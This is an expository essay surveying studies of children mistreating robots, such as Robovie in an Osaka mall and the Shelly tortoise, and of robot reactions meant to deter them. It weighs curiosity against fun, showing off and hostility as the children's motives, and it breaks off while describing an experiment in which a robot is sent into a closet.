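If children mistreat a robot to test what it will do, an observer should see them look at it afterwards, because otherwise they would learn nothing from the act. Once they know how the robot reacts, they have little reason to repeat the same act and some reason to try a new one.

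Suppose a girl steps in front of Robovie and it asks her to let it through. She learns that it can detect her and talk. When she blocks it again and hears the same request, she learns that the first one was no coincidence. By the tenth time, she has almost nothing left to learn from blocking it, but she still doesn't know what happens if she covers its eyes. If she keeps blocking it anyway and laughs each time, she probably wants something other than information.

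Covering a robot's eyes is the act that looks most like a test, and people have done it to several robots. Big Think's *Children Will Lead the Crusade Against Our Robotic Masters* quotes Nomura's team on children in the mall who put their hands over Robovie's eyes. In the laboratory experiment by Nishiwaki and colleagues, a few children also held a hand in front of the robot's eyes, although the adult helper had shown them only how to stand in the robot's way. *React to This! How Humans Challenge Interactive Agents using Nonverbal Behaviors* (Zhang, Burkanova and colleagues, 2024), a Canadian study of animated characters, reports that one adult held a hoodie in front of an on-screen robot to block its view.

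Covering a robot's eyes is a better way to find out whether it can see than to attack it, but researchers disagree about what the behavior means. Zhang and her co-authors class it as testing the character's sensors, while Nishiwaki's team suggest it could be a slight escalation of abuse. It might also be teasing, since children cover each other's eyes for fun.

### Exploring, playing and having an effect

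In 1966 the British psychologist Corinne Hutt published a study of how nursery-school children treat a new object. She gave them a red metal box with a lever that could be set to sound a bell or a buzzer. At first the children inspected the box and worked the lever intently. Later they relaxed and made the box part of their games. Hutt said they had moved from finding out what the object does to finding out what they could do with it. The children soon lost interest if the lever made no sound, but if it did, they kept working it over several sessions before they tired of it.

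A child who is exploring tends to have a serious or neutral expression, a raised heart rate and little attention for anything else, while a child who is playing is cheerful and easily distracted. *Exploring a Novel Object by Preschool Children* reports two later studies that offered children a box like Hutt's alongside three familiar toys, for ten minutes in one study and fifteen in the other. Observers used a checklist of 12 kinds of behaviour and saw the same typical sequence of exploration and play.

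If children treat robots in the same way, real testing should come early, and the children should look fairly serious while doing it. The behaviour at the German daycare centre fits this quite well, since the children shoved the robot repeatedly only after they had got to know it. In Hutt's terms, most of that shoving looks like play.

Hutt's work describes the order in which children do things, but other psychologists in the same period were asking why anyone pulls a lever at all. The leading theory of the 1930s and 1940s, by Clark Hull, treated all motivation as an attempt to reduce an uncomfortable drive, such as hunger or thirst (Psych Web, *Competence motivation*). It had difficulty explaining why a well-fed, rested toddler will bang a saucepan for ten minutes. In *Motivation reconsidered*, White (1959) proposed that people also have a drive to affect their surroundings, which he called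 effectance motivation, and that they get a feeling of efficacy when they succeed. Robert Woodworth was already writing in 1918 about behaviour connected with the "pleasure of being a cause" (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019).

This pleasure appears very early in life. John S. Watson, a Berkeley psychologist (not the behaviourist John B. Watson), studied how infants react when things respond to what they do. In 1972 he and Craig Ramey described two-month-old babies who had a mobile over their cots that turned when they moved their heads on a pillow. After several days, their mothers reported a lot of smiling and cooing at the mobile. Babies whose mobile turned regardless of what they did smiled and cooed much less.

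In *Response-contingent stimulation as a treatment for developmental failure in infancy*, Watson, Hayes and Vietze describe an eight-month-old girl whose development was roughly that of a six-week-old. She learned to turn a mobile by kicking a pressure-sensitive pillow, and around the same time she began to smile at the mobile and at her mother, which she had never done before. Because this was a single case, we can't rule out that she would have started smiling then anyway. But such learning is well established in infants. Bahrick and Watson (1985) cite several experiments in which babies of two or three months noticed that lights, tones or a mobile depended on their own kicking, sucking or sounds.

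Watson suspected that babies become interested in people partly because people respond to them in this way. If so, a robot that speaks whenever a child blocks it might attract the same kind of interest from children, much as the beeping blob in Takayama's account did from adults.

These findings support part of the probe reading, because they show that getting a reaction can be rewarding in itself. But a baby who turns the mobile for the two-hundredth time is not learning anything new. Curiosity about what the robot will do should fade once the child knows, while the pleasure of making it react can continue for at least a while after that. People who say that children are "testing" a robot usually don't distinguish these two motives. The robot in the mall gave children plenty of chances to enjoy its reactions, because a child could turn the 40 kg machine around just by standing still. According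 to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, it moved off in the opposite direction if someone ignored its request to step aside.

### What 23 children said

Over 13 days of observation in the Osaka mall, Nomura and colleagues interviewed children who had seriously abused the robot, including by physical contact. They obtained 23 valid interviews with children between five and nine years old, 20 of them boys. The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewer had set topics but could follow up on what a child said. The team wanted to know whether the children saw the robot as human-like, why they had abused it, and whether they thought it suffered.

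Press reports give most of the results as percentages, which convert to the following numbers of children.

| Answer | Percentage | Children out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Did it for enjoyment | 35% | 8 |
| Did it out of curiosity | 22% | 5 |
| Followed or responded to others | 17% | 4 |
| Robot was human-like | 74% | 17 |
| Robot was machine-like | 13% | 3 |

Elektor's *Robot Gets New Routines to Escape Bullying Children* wrongly applies the percentages for motive to 28 children. Nine children out of 28 would be 32% and ten would be 36%, so no whole number of children gives 35%. The other four percentages don't match a whole number of children out of 28 either, but all five do out of 23. The figure of 28 might include interviews that the team later discarded. Big Think gives the right number of children but says that every child who didn't see the robot as a machine saw it as human-like. That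 would be 20 children, but only 17 saw it that way.

Nomura's team concluded that most of the children had abused the robot because they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed abusing it. If each child gave one main reason, that majority is 13 of 23 children, combining eight who cited enjoyment with five who cited curiosity. Only the five who cited curiosity fit the idea that children are testing what the robot will do. With so few interviews, the true proportion of such children motivated by curiosity could be anywhere from about 10% to 42%. The results also don't show that enjoyment is the more common motive. If the two were equally common, 13 children would still split at least as unevenly as eight to five more than half the time.

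"Enjoyment" could mean several things, so it would help to know what the eight enjoyed. A boy who says it was fun may have liked the way the robot pleaded with him, in which case he wanted a reaction, as White and Watson would expect. He may instead have liked hitting the plastic or hearing his friends laugh.

About half of the children thought the robot could perceive what they were doing to it. IEEE Spectrum reports the stronger claim that half believed their behaviour was "stressful or painful" for the robot. These claims differ, since a smoke alarm can detect smoke without minding it. Either way, the even split seems consistent with the probe reading, because people test what they are unsure about, but it doesn't show that any one child was unsure. Some may have been certain that the robot felt what they did and others certain that it didn't. The children also answered after they had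 hit the robot, so some may have been reporting what they had just found out.

The children's answers may also be unreliable because an adult questioned them just after they had been kicking an expensive robot. A child might say "I wanted to see what it would do" as an excuse, whatever the real reason. But more of the children said they had enjoyed what they did than gave that reason, and enjoyment is a poor excuse, so they can't all have been trying to look good.

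Even children who answer honestly may not know why they kicked a robot. Adults often don't know why they did something either, so researchers should be at least as cautious about a young child's explanation. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

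The interviews also lack a comparison group. Nomura's team interviewed only children who had abused the robot, so they could not tell whether those children were more curious than children who had behaved well. Perhaps nearly every child in the mall wondered what the robot would do, in which case curiosity would not explain why some of them hit it.

Nishiwaki's team came closer to this, because they interviewed all 23 children in their experiment, however much each had blocked the robot. Thirteen said they were curious about its behaviour or amused by it. One said, "It was scary, but I wanted to hear what the robot would say". Another felt sorry for it but put curiosity first. These are the clearest statements by children that they blocked a robot to get a reaction. However, the interviewers had asked how the children felt about the robot's reactions, which invites answers about reactions,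 and an adult had told the children to try blocking it.

The children learned a lot about the robot. Nineteen of them could describe how its behaviour had changed while they were with at least one version of it. Some also noticed how it differed from a person: one pointed out that a person would have walked around them, and another thought it strange that the robot said nothing when followed. But people can learn from something they do for fun, so what the children learned doesn't show why they acted as they did.

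### Punches aimed at a screen

Zhang, Burkanova and colleagues (2026), in *How Neurotypical and Autistic Children Interact Nonverbally with Anthropomorphic Agents*, recorded children's gestures towards animated characters that could react to them. They recruited 14 children aged 7 to 12, ten of them autistic, at a university summer camp in Canada. Each child stood in front of a large television and spent about a minute with each of six characters: a robot, a human, a penguin, a pufferfish, a banana and a toilet. Cameras tracked the face and upper body of a hidden operator, whose movements controlled the characters.

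The researchers asked children under ten what they would do to play with the character, and older children what they would do to interact with it. They recorded 563 interactions, and the children started 537 of them. The gestures included 34 attacks and 20 insults or taunts. The attacks included 13 punches, eight kicks and eight slaps, all aimed at the air in front of the screen. The most common insults were sticking out the tongue and making an L for "loser" on the forehead. The children also waved hello 55 times and stroked the characters 28 times, mostly the penguin.

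These counts can't be converted into meaningful percentages, because a single interaction could contain several gestures and one child could have thrown most of the punches. But they do show that some children will attack a character within a minute or so of meeting it, without being prompted or provoked.

One of the 14 children tested the characters the most inventively and never attacked them. This child mostly ignored the suggestion to use gestures and drew pictures instead, apparently to find out what the characters could see and understand. The child showed the penguin a drawing of an igloo to ask about its family. When the banana showed little interest in a drawing of a banana, the child fetched a real one from a lunchbox and held it up to the screen. The child also switched off the lights and showed the toilet a drawing of a ghost.

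The researchers had to leave this child out of the gesture counts, but the case is a problem for the view that children are testing what the robot will do. Children who only want to know that have many ways to find out, most of which don't involve hitting the robot. Anyone who explains a kick as a test also has to explain why the child chose to kick. The child may expect a kick to get a bigger reaction than a wave, or may have already tried waving.

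The study also shows how hard it is to recognise a test by watching. One child flapped a hand rapidly throughout the sessions. A researcher with expertise in autism thought the child might be checking whether the character would respond. A camp organiser had noticed the child sometimes holding both hands together, which suggested the child was trying to suppress the flapping. Both adults had far more time to study the child than a passer-by in a mall would.

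The team had used the same characters in their 2024 study, with 20 adults. In a pilot, they told five people that they could do whatever they liked, but these participants reported little motivation to start anything. So the researchers asked the main group to test what each character could and couldn't do physically, emotionally and socially. The adults had 1,169 interactions with the characters, including 19 attacks, seven raised middle fingers and two taunts.

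The adults were told to test the character and some of them threw punches, so attacking a character can be a way of testing it. Zhang, Etesam and Lim (2025), in *React to This (RTT)*, compare these attacks to the behaviour of the children in the mall. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't establish the children's motive, because people may also punch when they are angry or bored.

The idea that the children were probing the robot also doesn't obviously explain why 13 children who hadn't been asked to test anything made more attacking gestures than 20 adults who had. Four of the children's 34 attacks were pokes, which the adult study had counted as ordinary physical contact, but even without those the children made far more attacks. Children may test more roughly than adults, but it's more likely that many of these children were play-fighting, since the researchers had asked the younger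 ones how they would play.

In the adult study, the operator had instructions to act hurt or angry when someone was aggressive, and to pretend that any physical contact was really happening. Attacking a character therefore reliably got a lively reaction. Robovie's reactions in the mall were much less lively, and it mainly responded to obstruction with a polite request.

None of this took place in public or involved a real robot. A child who punches the air in front of a television can't hurt a hand, break anything or knock anyone over. Each child was also invited to interact, and an adult in the room occasionally suggested actions such as stroking the character. Zhang and colleagues expect people to set a physical robot harder challenges, especially ones that involve touching it, but their studies can't confirm that.

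### Fun, showing off and hostility

The main alternatives to the view that children are testing the robot are that they mistreat it for fun, to impress somebody, or to hurt or dominate it. A child can have several of these motives at once and can switch between them within a few minutes. But we would expect the child to respond differently to a change in the robot's behaviour depending on the motive.

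| What the child wants | The robot becomes predictable | The robot stops responding | The robot reacts more strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| To find out what it does | Stops, or tries something new | Tries harder for a short time, then leaves | Does it more, until the reaction is familiar |
| To have fun making it react | Carries on for longer | Tries harder for a short time, then leaves | Does it more if the reaction is funny |
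| To impress others | Carries on while they watch | Carries on if they still laugh | Does it more, because it looks braver |
| To hurt or dominate it | Carries on | Hits harder, or gives up | Does it more if the robot seems hurt, less if it seems dangerous |

Whether children keep testing a robot once they can predict its response should distinguish curiosity from their other motives. After the girl in front of Robovie has heard the same request three times, curiosity gives her no reason to block it again. She might still do it for fun, since children happily repeat a joke long after it has stopped being a surprise. She might also want to show friends who haven't seen it yet, or to push the robot around.

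A robot that stops responding is a less useful test, because curious children and children who enjoyed its reactions should both try harder at first. The curious ones would be checking whether it had really stopped. In a 1990 study, Michael Lewis and his colleagues saw infants try harder too. They let two- to eight-month-olds switch on a picture and music by pulling a string tied to one arm. When the researchers disconnected the string, the infants pulled harder and many looked angry. They may have wanted to know what had gone wrong or just wanted the music back. A boy who kicks a robot harder after it goes silent could likewise be curious or want its reactions back.

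Stronger reactions could increase mistreatment for any of the four motives. An angry robot interests the curious child, amuses the playful one, makes the show-off look brave, and shows the hostile child that the provocation worked. But a frightened child may stop, whatever the motive. An experimenter who finds that children block a robot less when it reacts more angrily has found a deterrent, but has learned little about why they were blocking it. This applies to the experiment by Nishiwaki's team, which varied how angrily the robot reacted.

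### Which evidence tells them apart

Much of what observers have recorded, such as the move from blocking the robot to hitting it, fits every one of these motives. A curious child might hit the robot because there is nothing more to learn from blocking it, and a playful child because blocking it has become boring. A child who is showing off might do it to outdo a friend, and a hostile child because nobody has stopped the milder attacks.

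Other children's acts accompany every step of the escalation, which could be evidence of showing off, but company also makes children explore more. In *The Effects of Toy Novelty and Social Interaction on the Exploratory Behavior* (1975), preschool children who had another child of the same sex with them spent more time with a large, colourful new toy than children who played alone. A group of boys around a robot may therefore be rougher partly because each boy is more willing to investigate it.

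The laboratory experiment gives better evidence on this point. No other children were in the room, yet most of the children blocked the robot on their own in all four sessions and paid almost no attention to the adult in the corner. So children will block a robot even without friends to impress. They did little worse than stand in its way (one lay down in front of it and pretended to sleep), so the experiment doesn't show whether they would also kick a robot without friends present.

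Hostility explains some of the evidence poorly. A child who wants to hurt a robot has to believe it can be hurt, and only about half of the children in the mall thought the robot suffered or could perceive what they did. In the laboratory, 15 of the 23 children said at least some of the robots looked troubled. But the child who felt sorry for the robot and blocked it out of curiosity evidently saw its distress as a drawback. Another thought it "perfectly fine if robots are in trouble", which sounds more indifferent than cruel. This doesn't rule out a milder kind of hostility, like the annoyance that makes people kick a vending machine.

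When children keep repeating an act, curiosity is a less likely motive. IEEE Spectrum mentions a child in the mall who called the robot an idiot eight times. If the child had wanted to find out whether the robot minded, two or three times would have been enough. In the laboratory, the children who followed the robot continued for some time even though it didn't react. They may have been waiting for it to notice, but it seems at least as likely that they enjoyed following it.

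Researchers might learn more about this from existing recordings than from further interviews. A coder could note where each child looks in the two seconds after a kick. A child who is testing the robot should look at the robot, and one who is showing off should look at a friend. Following Hutt, the coder could also note whether the child looks serious or is laughing. One of the Canadian children kept making a gesture like a telescope without waiting for any response, and the researchers could not say what it meant. If the child had paused each time and watched the character, testing would have been a much more likely explanation.

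For the children in the mall, curiosity is probably a better explanation for the first time a child blocks the robot than for the tenth. But the interviews may underestimate the role of curiosity, because Nomura's definition of abuse excludes the clearest example of testing, a child who kicks the robot once, sees that little happens and leaves satisfied.

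## Which robot reactions stop the mistreatment?

Robovie's polite request to be let through did little to stop the children in the Osaka mall, so engineers have tried stronger reactions. How children respond to each one also gives some evidence of their motives.

Talking more forcefully has mostly failed. Nishiwaki and colleagues note that strong, emotional and polite wording all worked badly in a 2015 study in the mall. Mark Scheeff's team had the impression that angry expressions calmed the boys who were rough with Sparky, but that its other emotional expressions tended to make things worse. The South Korean company Naver Labs had a service robot called AROUND sound a warning when it detected abuse, but the engineer Jason Choi says in IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn* that this didn't help much. Lebrun and colleagues, whose NAO asked people to leave it alone, suggest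 that a protest can encourage people to carry on if they find it funny.

### Leaving before the trouble starts

Brščić and colleagues gave up on persuading children and had Robovie keep away from places where abuse was likely. Their statistical model estimated the risk from how long an encounter had lasted, how many pedestrians were around, and whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. The robot couldn't tell anyone's age, so it used that height to separate children from adults.

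To choose an escape route, a robot needs to predict the risk of abuse at the time it arrives, because people keep moving while it travels. At half a metre a second, it needs 40 seconds to reach a shop entrance 20 metres away, and the adults who were standing there may have left by then. The team therefore combined the model with a simulator of how pedestrians move, so the robot could predict where abuse was likely and head somewhere busier, or towards taller people, before it happened.

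When the team had the robot move close to adults in the mall, children abused it less. This is little evidence of why children abuse robots, because a nearby parent makes it harder for a child to do so whether the child is curious, showing off or trying to hurt the robot. It is also unclear why being near adults helped. Parents may have stepped in, the children may have expected them to, or the robot may have spent less time with unaccompanied children.

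Choi, by contrast, says that fleeing robots, like robots that give warnings, excite people's curiosity and keep the abuse going. The two findings are compatible if timing matters. A robot that leaves before anyone has blocked it seems to be going about its business, but one that runs from a child who has just slapped it gives the child a reason to slap it again and something to chase.

Escaping also forces the robot to interrupt its task, as Nishiwaki's team point out. If its job is to patrol a quiet corridor, it can't do that after escaping to a crowded food court, so the children have kept it from working without touching it.

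### A tortoise that hides

A robot can also stay where it is and stop being fun. *Designing Shelly* (Ku, Choi and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot tortoise that does this. Shelly is large enough for five to seven children to play with at once. Vibration sensors in its shell detect touches and blows, and it shows moods with coloured lights and by wiggling its head and four limbs. If a child hits, kicks or lifts it, Shelly pulls its head and limbs into the shell, turns off its lights and stays like that for a fixed time.

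The effect depended on how long Shelly hid. When it hid for 14 seconds, children abused it significantly less than when it didn't hide at all. At 7 seconds, abuse increased because the children treated the hiding as a reward. At 28 seconds, they got bored and left, which protects the robot but defeats the purpose of a toy.

The 7-second result is some of the best evidence that children hit robots to get a reaction. A head that disappears when you hit the shell and soon pops out again makes a good game, much like peekaboo. The game is less rewarding when the child has to wait longer for the same reaction. A child who mainly wanted to hurt Shelly would have less reason to care whether it came back after 7 seconds or 14.

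It is harder to see curiosity in these results, because the researchers told the children beforehand that Shelly would get scared and hide if they abused it. A child might want to see that happen, but seeing it once or twice should satisfy their curiosity. If the 7-second version increased abuse because children kept making Shelly hide, they were probably enjoying an effect they already understood. Choi did see children who seemed curious in a stricter sense. Some hit Shelly to see how it would respond, and some wondered how much it would behave like a real animal.

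Part of the reduction in mistreatment may have come from other children, with Shelly's hiding only giving them a reason to object. When Shelly stopped playing because one child had hit it, others who wanted to continue complained, and eventually the offender stopped. Children who had met Shelly at an earlier test introduced it to newcomers as a tortoise "that you shouldn't hit but pet".

This is the opposite of what the escalation model describes in Osaka, where companions join in and cheer. The difference may be that Shelly's hiding ends the game for everyone, including children who never touched it. With Robovie, blocking the robot is the game, so the friends who are watching lose nothing. But Choi also saw children start hitting Shelly's shell because another child had, and enjoy doing it together.

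Choi thinks other robots could use the same method. A service robot might greet people warmly and stop when it detects abuse. This could work if children want the greeting, but a patrolling robot has much less to withhold. If Robovie stood silently for 14 seconds when a child blocked its path, it would be doing roughly what the child was trying to make it do. Ku and colleagues describe their evaluation of Shelly's behaviours as early-stage, so the exact number of seconds may not suit other robots.

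Parents also use withdrawal to discipline children. Psychologists, following Martin Hoffman's work in the 1960s, distinguish three approaches to discipline. In power assertion, the parent threatens or punishes the child. In love-withdrawal, the parent turns away, ignores the child or shows disappointment. In induction, the parent explains how the act affects somebody else. In 2019 Jorge Gallego Pérez and colleagues used parents' disciplining styles as a model for how a social robot could prevent misbehaviour. According to Nishiwaki's team, the result shows that love-withdrawal has the potential to counter robot abuse.

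Love-withdrawal probably wouldn't work on a child who has just met the robot in a mall, because it depends on the child valuing the relationship. A toddler who hugs a NAO every Monday might mind if it turned away, but a boy who met Robovie three minutes ago would mind only if he had grown attached to it very quickly. Shelly's method doesn't depend on affection, because children can miss a toy's lights and movements without caring whether it seems to like them.

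### Three kinds of anger

Anger is a common human response to being blocked repeatedly, but few researchers had made a robot act angry to change people's behavior. Earlier examples included some tour-guide robots that made angry faces at visitors who stayed in their way, and Scheeff's impression of the boys around Sparky. Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda tested anger in the same laboratory experiment that produced the children's remarks about curiosity.

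To find out what an angry robot should do, researchers showed ten members of their laboratory videos of real abuse from the mall and asked how they would behave in the robot's place. Some would have tried to startle the child, some would have refused to engage, and others would have asked the child why they were doing this. The researchers turned these answers into furious, quiet and scolding anger. They then had colleagues act out each type while the first author pestered them, and adapted the gestures to what Robovie could do.

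The furious robot turned left and right on the spot, swung an arm as if to shake the child off, and spoke in a loud, fast, high voice ("Get out of the way, now!"). The quiet one looked down, moved its arm as if it had a clenched fist, and warned in a low voice that it was getting angry. The scolding robot pointed at the child and lectured, saying for example that the victim of bullying almost always finds it unpleasant, however funny it seems to the bully. The researchers deliberately made the lecture slightly too hard for a child, because adults in earlier work had been less willing to destroy a robot that seemed intelligent.

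A number from 0 to 100 controlled how angry the robot acted. It rose by 2 points for every second that somebody blocked the robot and fell by half a point for every second that nobody did. Below 65, the robot only made calm requests. It showed mild anger from 65 and strong anger from 95. If the number was at 0 when a child stepped in front of the robot and stayed there, mild anger began after 32.5 seconds and strong anger after 47.5.

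The robot took much longer to calm down. Starting from 100, it needed 70 seconds without an obstruction to return to polite requests. A child who blocked the robot for 10 seconds in every 30 would raise the level by 20 points each time, and it would fall by only 10 before the next obstruction, so the robot would eventually become angry. The level would stay constant only if the child blocked the robot for a fifth of the time.

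Under this rule, the robot gets angry quickly and calms down slowly, as people tend to, but it doesn't track who provoked it. If a boy in a mall blocked the robot for 50 seconds and ran off, a girl who stopped half a minute later just to look would meet an angry robot. This couldn't happen in the laboratory, where each child was alone with the robot and an adult helper.

### Four sessions with Robovie

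The 23 children, twelve boys and eleven girls, each met the robot four times for six minutes. The robot stayed calm in one session and used one type of anger in each of the others. It wore a different hat and name tag each time so it could pass for four robots. The researchers presented the sessions as breaks from arithmetic problems and varied their order from child to child.

The helper who invited the blocking was a student who didn't know the hypotheses. The helper withdrew only after the child had seen both the mild and the strong anger, so the children already knew how the robot would react when the researchers began to count. If a child wasn't interacting with the robot three or five minutes into the session, the helper came over and encouraged them once to try again.

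| Robot's reaction | Children who called it angry | Children who called it scary | Number of obstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm requests | 4 | 0 | 4.65 on average |
| Furious anger | 10 | 9 | 2.91 on average (p = .011) |
| Quiet anger | 11 | 5 | No significant difference from calm (p = 1) |
| Scolding anger | 9 | 7 | No significant difference from calm (p = .158) |

Furious anger reduced the average number of obstructions by 1.74 per session, or about 37%. For the overall test of the four conditions, the paper reports an F value (12.696) that is much too large for its p-value (.013). The F value is probably a misprint, because the reported effect size corresponds to an F of about 3.9, which matches the p-value. The averages and the direct comparison with the calm robot don't depend on this F value.

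The researchers found a significant difference only between the furious robot and the calm one. The furious robot didn't differ significantly from the other angry ones, so the experiment doesn't show that fury works better than scolding. The scolding robot may also have had some effect. The researchers appear to have multiplied each p-value by six, the usual correction for making six comparisons. Without that correction, the p-value for scolding would be about .026. With 23 children, a modest effect could easily fail to reach significance.

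The children did not spend significantly less time in the robot's way in any condition. Nishiwaki's team attributed this to a few children who blocked every version for a very long time and seemed not to be deterred at all. Alternatively, the furious robot might have led to fewer but longer obstructions, since a child who stays to hear the whole outburst counts as one obstruction, while a child who steps in and out of a calm robot's path counts as several. But the average total time was also somewhat lower with the furious robot than with the calm one, so this is unlikely to explain the whole drop in the number of obstructions.

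A difference in procedure might also have affected the results. The calm robot had no anger to demonstrate, so the helper may have withdrawn sooner in that session, giving the children more time alone with the robot and more time to block it. But his later encouragement would have brought some frightened children back to the furious robot, making it look less effective than it was.

### Was it fear or the message?

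The researchers guess that the furious robot worked because it was scary, although they didn't measure fear directly. Anger might also tell a child that blocking is wrong, since some psychologists think that people evolved anger partly to signal that someone has treated them unjustly. But then all three types of anger should have worked, because the children rated all three as clearly angrier than the calm robot.

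The interviews fit that guess fairly well. Nine children called the furious robot scary, seven the scolding one and five the quiet one. The evidence for an effect follows the same order, strongest for the furious robot and weakest for the quiet one. But three conditions are too few to conclude much, especially since some children may have been frightened without saying so.

The children thought the scolding robot was smarter than the furious or quiet one, but they didn't block it any less. In the interviews, two children said unprompted that it was smarter, and another compared it to a typical mother. The scolding robot talked about victims' feelings, which is close to what Hoffman called induction, but the researchers had chosen words that seven-year-olds would struggle to follow. The result therefore doesn't show that explaining things to children fails.

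A child could be both afraid of the robot and interested in it. One explained, "I don't want to go near scary things, but I was more curious". Another was amused when the robot got angry. A child who could put up with the fear could usually hear something new, because the robot had several lines for each type of anger. One child was most thrilled by the furious robot, although that version reduced blocking on average.

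The robot's anger may therefore work less well the longer children know the robot. One child remarked that robots don't hit, but a person might. A child who realizes this knows that the shouting has no consequences, and after a few more visits could start to enjoy it. The experiment's six-minute sessions were too short to show whether that happens, and they didn't include friends whom a child might want to impress.

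### Should a robot frighten children?

Nishiwaki's team treat whether anger is acceptable as a separate question from whether it works. Their main argument for anger is that it might prevent serious abuse. In a school with a bullying problem, for example, letting children abuse a robot could encourage them to bully each other. Limited anger might be acceptable there if parents and teachers agreed to it. The team would also have the robot get angry much more slowly than in the laboratory, and only at children who kept ignoring polite requests, after other methods had failed.

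One argument for letting a robot show anger is that most people think it natural for a dog to get angry if somebody keeps poking it. Designers already give robots other lifelike emotions, so it isn't obvious why anger should be the exception. But a dog's anger evolved to protect the dog, whereas someone has to decide whether and when a robot will shout at children.

They also consider the opposing view that a robot should never scare people, even if nothing else stops the abuse. Adults could teach children to leave robots alone, as they teach them not to mistreat animals. They ask who would be responsible if a robot's outburst frightened a child too much, and conclude that the matter needs more debate.

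Onlookers may judge an angry robot more harshly than an angry person. For *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed people 16 video clips of violence and abuse against a robot or a human. Viewers found abuse of the robot and the human about equally immoral, but they thought worse of the robot than of the human when the victim fought back. The furious Robovie only shouted and waved an arm, but a parent who comes out of a shop while it is yelling at a seven-year-old won't have seen the child blocking it for the previous half-minute.

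On current evidence, a robot's anger seems to prevent too little obstruction to justify frightening children. The furious robot prevented fewer than two obstructions per child in a six-minute session, and nine of the 23 children called it scary. Four of the 23 spent less than ten seconds in total blocking any robot across the four sessions, so they would have had nothing to learn from an outburst in a mall. The case for anger would be stronger if it stopped kicks, but the experiment couldn't test this because nobody kicked the robot.

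### Getting other people to step in

A robot that can't stop a child from mistreating it might get a bystander to step in. *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 48 adults in the United States, using a tabletop toy robot called Cozmo.

Each participant learned Braille letters on a tablet alongside a young man who was secretly working for the researchers. He made mistakes on purpose and responded to them by mistreating the robot. At first he only insulted it, with names like "stupid toy". Later he lifted it, pushed its head down, shook it and knocked it over. The experimenter had left the room, so nobody in charge was there to object.

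The robot ignored the abuse, shut down for 15 seconds, or acted sad and then angry. For half of the participants, it also seemed to care how the two players did, making happy movements after correct answers and sad ones after mistakes. That makes six versions of the robot, each tested with about eight people.

Most participants intervened. More said they had done so if the robot had seemed to care about their results, but more physically moved it in response to the abuse if it had been indifferent. It is therefore hard to say which version got more help. People may remember defending a robot they liked even if they didn't, or they may have defended it verbally without moving it.

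The shutdown distressed people most and made them notice the insults more, although Tan and colleagues had expected the sad and angry reactions to bring the most help. A robot that goes limp after someone swears at it may look hurt or broken. Shutting down is a way of withdrawing, like Shelly's hiding, but here it affected the witness rather than the offender. In a mall, a blank-faced robot might worry a passing adult, while the child who caused it might just think they had switched it off.

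In a 2020 study by Joe Connolly and colleagues, people were more likely to step in when someone mistreated a yellow Cozmo robot if the other robots with it looked sad about the treatment, IEEE Spectrum reports. Some people told the offender to stop or physically interrupted the abuse. Others responded more mildly, for example by touching the robot afterwards to check that it was all right, or by telling it "It's OK yellow."

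These adults sat close to a small robot, with very few other people present. Someone walking through a mall can assume that another shopper or the child's parent will deal with the mistreatment. Sanoubari, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Can Robots Be Bullied*, also found that people were less willing to intervene for a bullied robot than for a bullied human.

Children might be better placed to help, since they are often the ones present. According to research reviewed by Tan and colleagues, schoolchildren step in unprompted in 20 to 25% of bullying episodes. In one study of elementary-school children, this stopped the bullying more than half the time. If both figures held for robots, other children would end more than a tenth of the episodes. Children can step in for a robot, as those who scolded Shelly's attackers did, at least when they have their own reason to want it back.

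### Do the results fit curiosity?

Robot reactions aimed at the children themselves are more informative on this question than the bystander studies. Like the escape trial, the bystander studies add little here, because the offender in Tan's experiment was following a script.

The results with Shelly fit the broad idea that children act on robots to make them respond. A quick, amusing reaction increased the hitting, and a longer interruption reduced it. Pleasure in causing an effect fits these results better than a wish to learn what the robot would do, since the children already knew how Shelly would react to being hit.

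In the anger experiment, what the children said supports curiosity as a motive more strongly than their behaviour does. The calm robot offered a curious child the least, because it made simple requests and the helper had already shown the child what happened when someone stood in its way. Yet the children blocked it more than four times on average. The quiet robot was more varied and less scary than the furious one, but there is no sign that children blocked it more often than they blocked the calm robot. Fear may have offset some of the extra interest, and the helper's invitation may have encouraged the children to keep blocking the robot in every condition.

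The furious robot is the least helpful case. Fear could have stopped a curious child and a playful one alike.

A better experiment would change what children can learn from the robot without making it more frightening. One group could meet a calm robot that says something new each time a child blocks it, and another group could meet one that always repeats the same sentence. If the children are curious, those who hear the same sentence should give up sooner. A third group could meet a robot that replays the reactions another child triggered, with the same timing, regardless of what the current child does. John S. Watson and Craig Ramey made a similar comparison with babies and mobiles. If children lost interest in the third robot but kept blocking the one that repeated itself, that would suggest they care more about causing a reaction than about finding out what it will be.

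## What do the acts show about children's sense of power and rules?

A child who keeps blocking Robovie is ignoring a polite request to move. Most seven-year-olds know they should step aside when a person asks to get past. The children in the mall may have thought this rule didn't apply to robots, or they may have known they were breaking it and enjoyed doing so.

### Moral rules and conventions

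The psychologist Elliot Turiel argued in 1983 that children distinguish between moral rules and conventions. Moral rules, such as the one against hitting people, protect others from harm and unfairness. Conventions, such as calling a teacher by her surname, keep a group orderly, and the group could have chosen different ones. To find out which kind of rule a child has in mind, psychologists ask whether breaking it would be wrong if the teacher or school allowed it. Young children tend to say that hitting would still be wrong, but that using the teacher's first name would be fine.

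People in different cultures draw the line between moral rules and custom in different places. In 1987 Richard Shweder and his colleagues reported that people in an Indian temple town treated some rules about food and mourning as moral, while Americans saw them as custom. Children in a Japanese mall may therefore not judge robots the way American children do.

### Robovie goes into a closet

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 90 children in the United States watch an adult send a Robovie away despite its protests. The children were aged 9, 12 and 15, with 30 in each age group and equal numbers of boys and girls. Takayuki Kanda also worked on the mall studies, so the research groups overlap.

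Each child first spent about 15 minutes getting to know the robot. It shook hands, talked about coral at an aquarium and asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave it. Then the child and the robot played a guessing game. In the middle of the robot's turn, a second experimenter came in and told it to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more.

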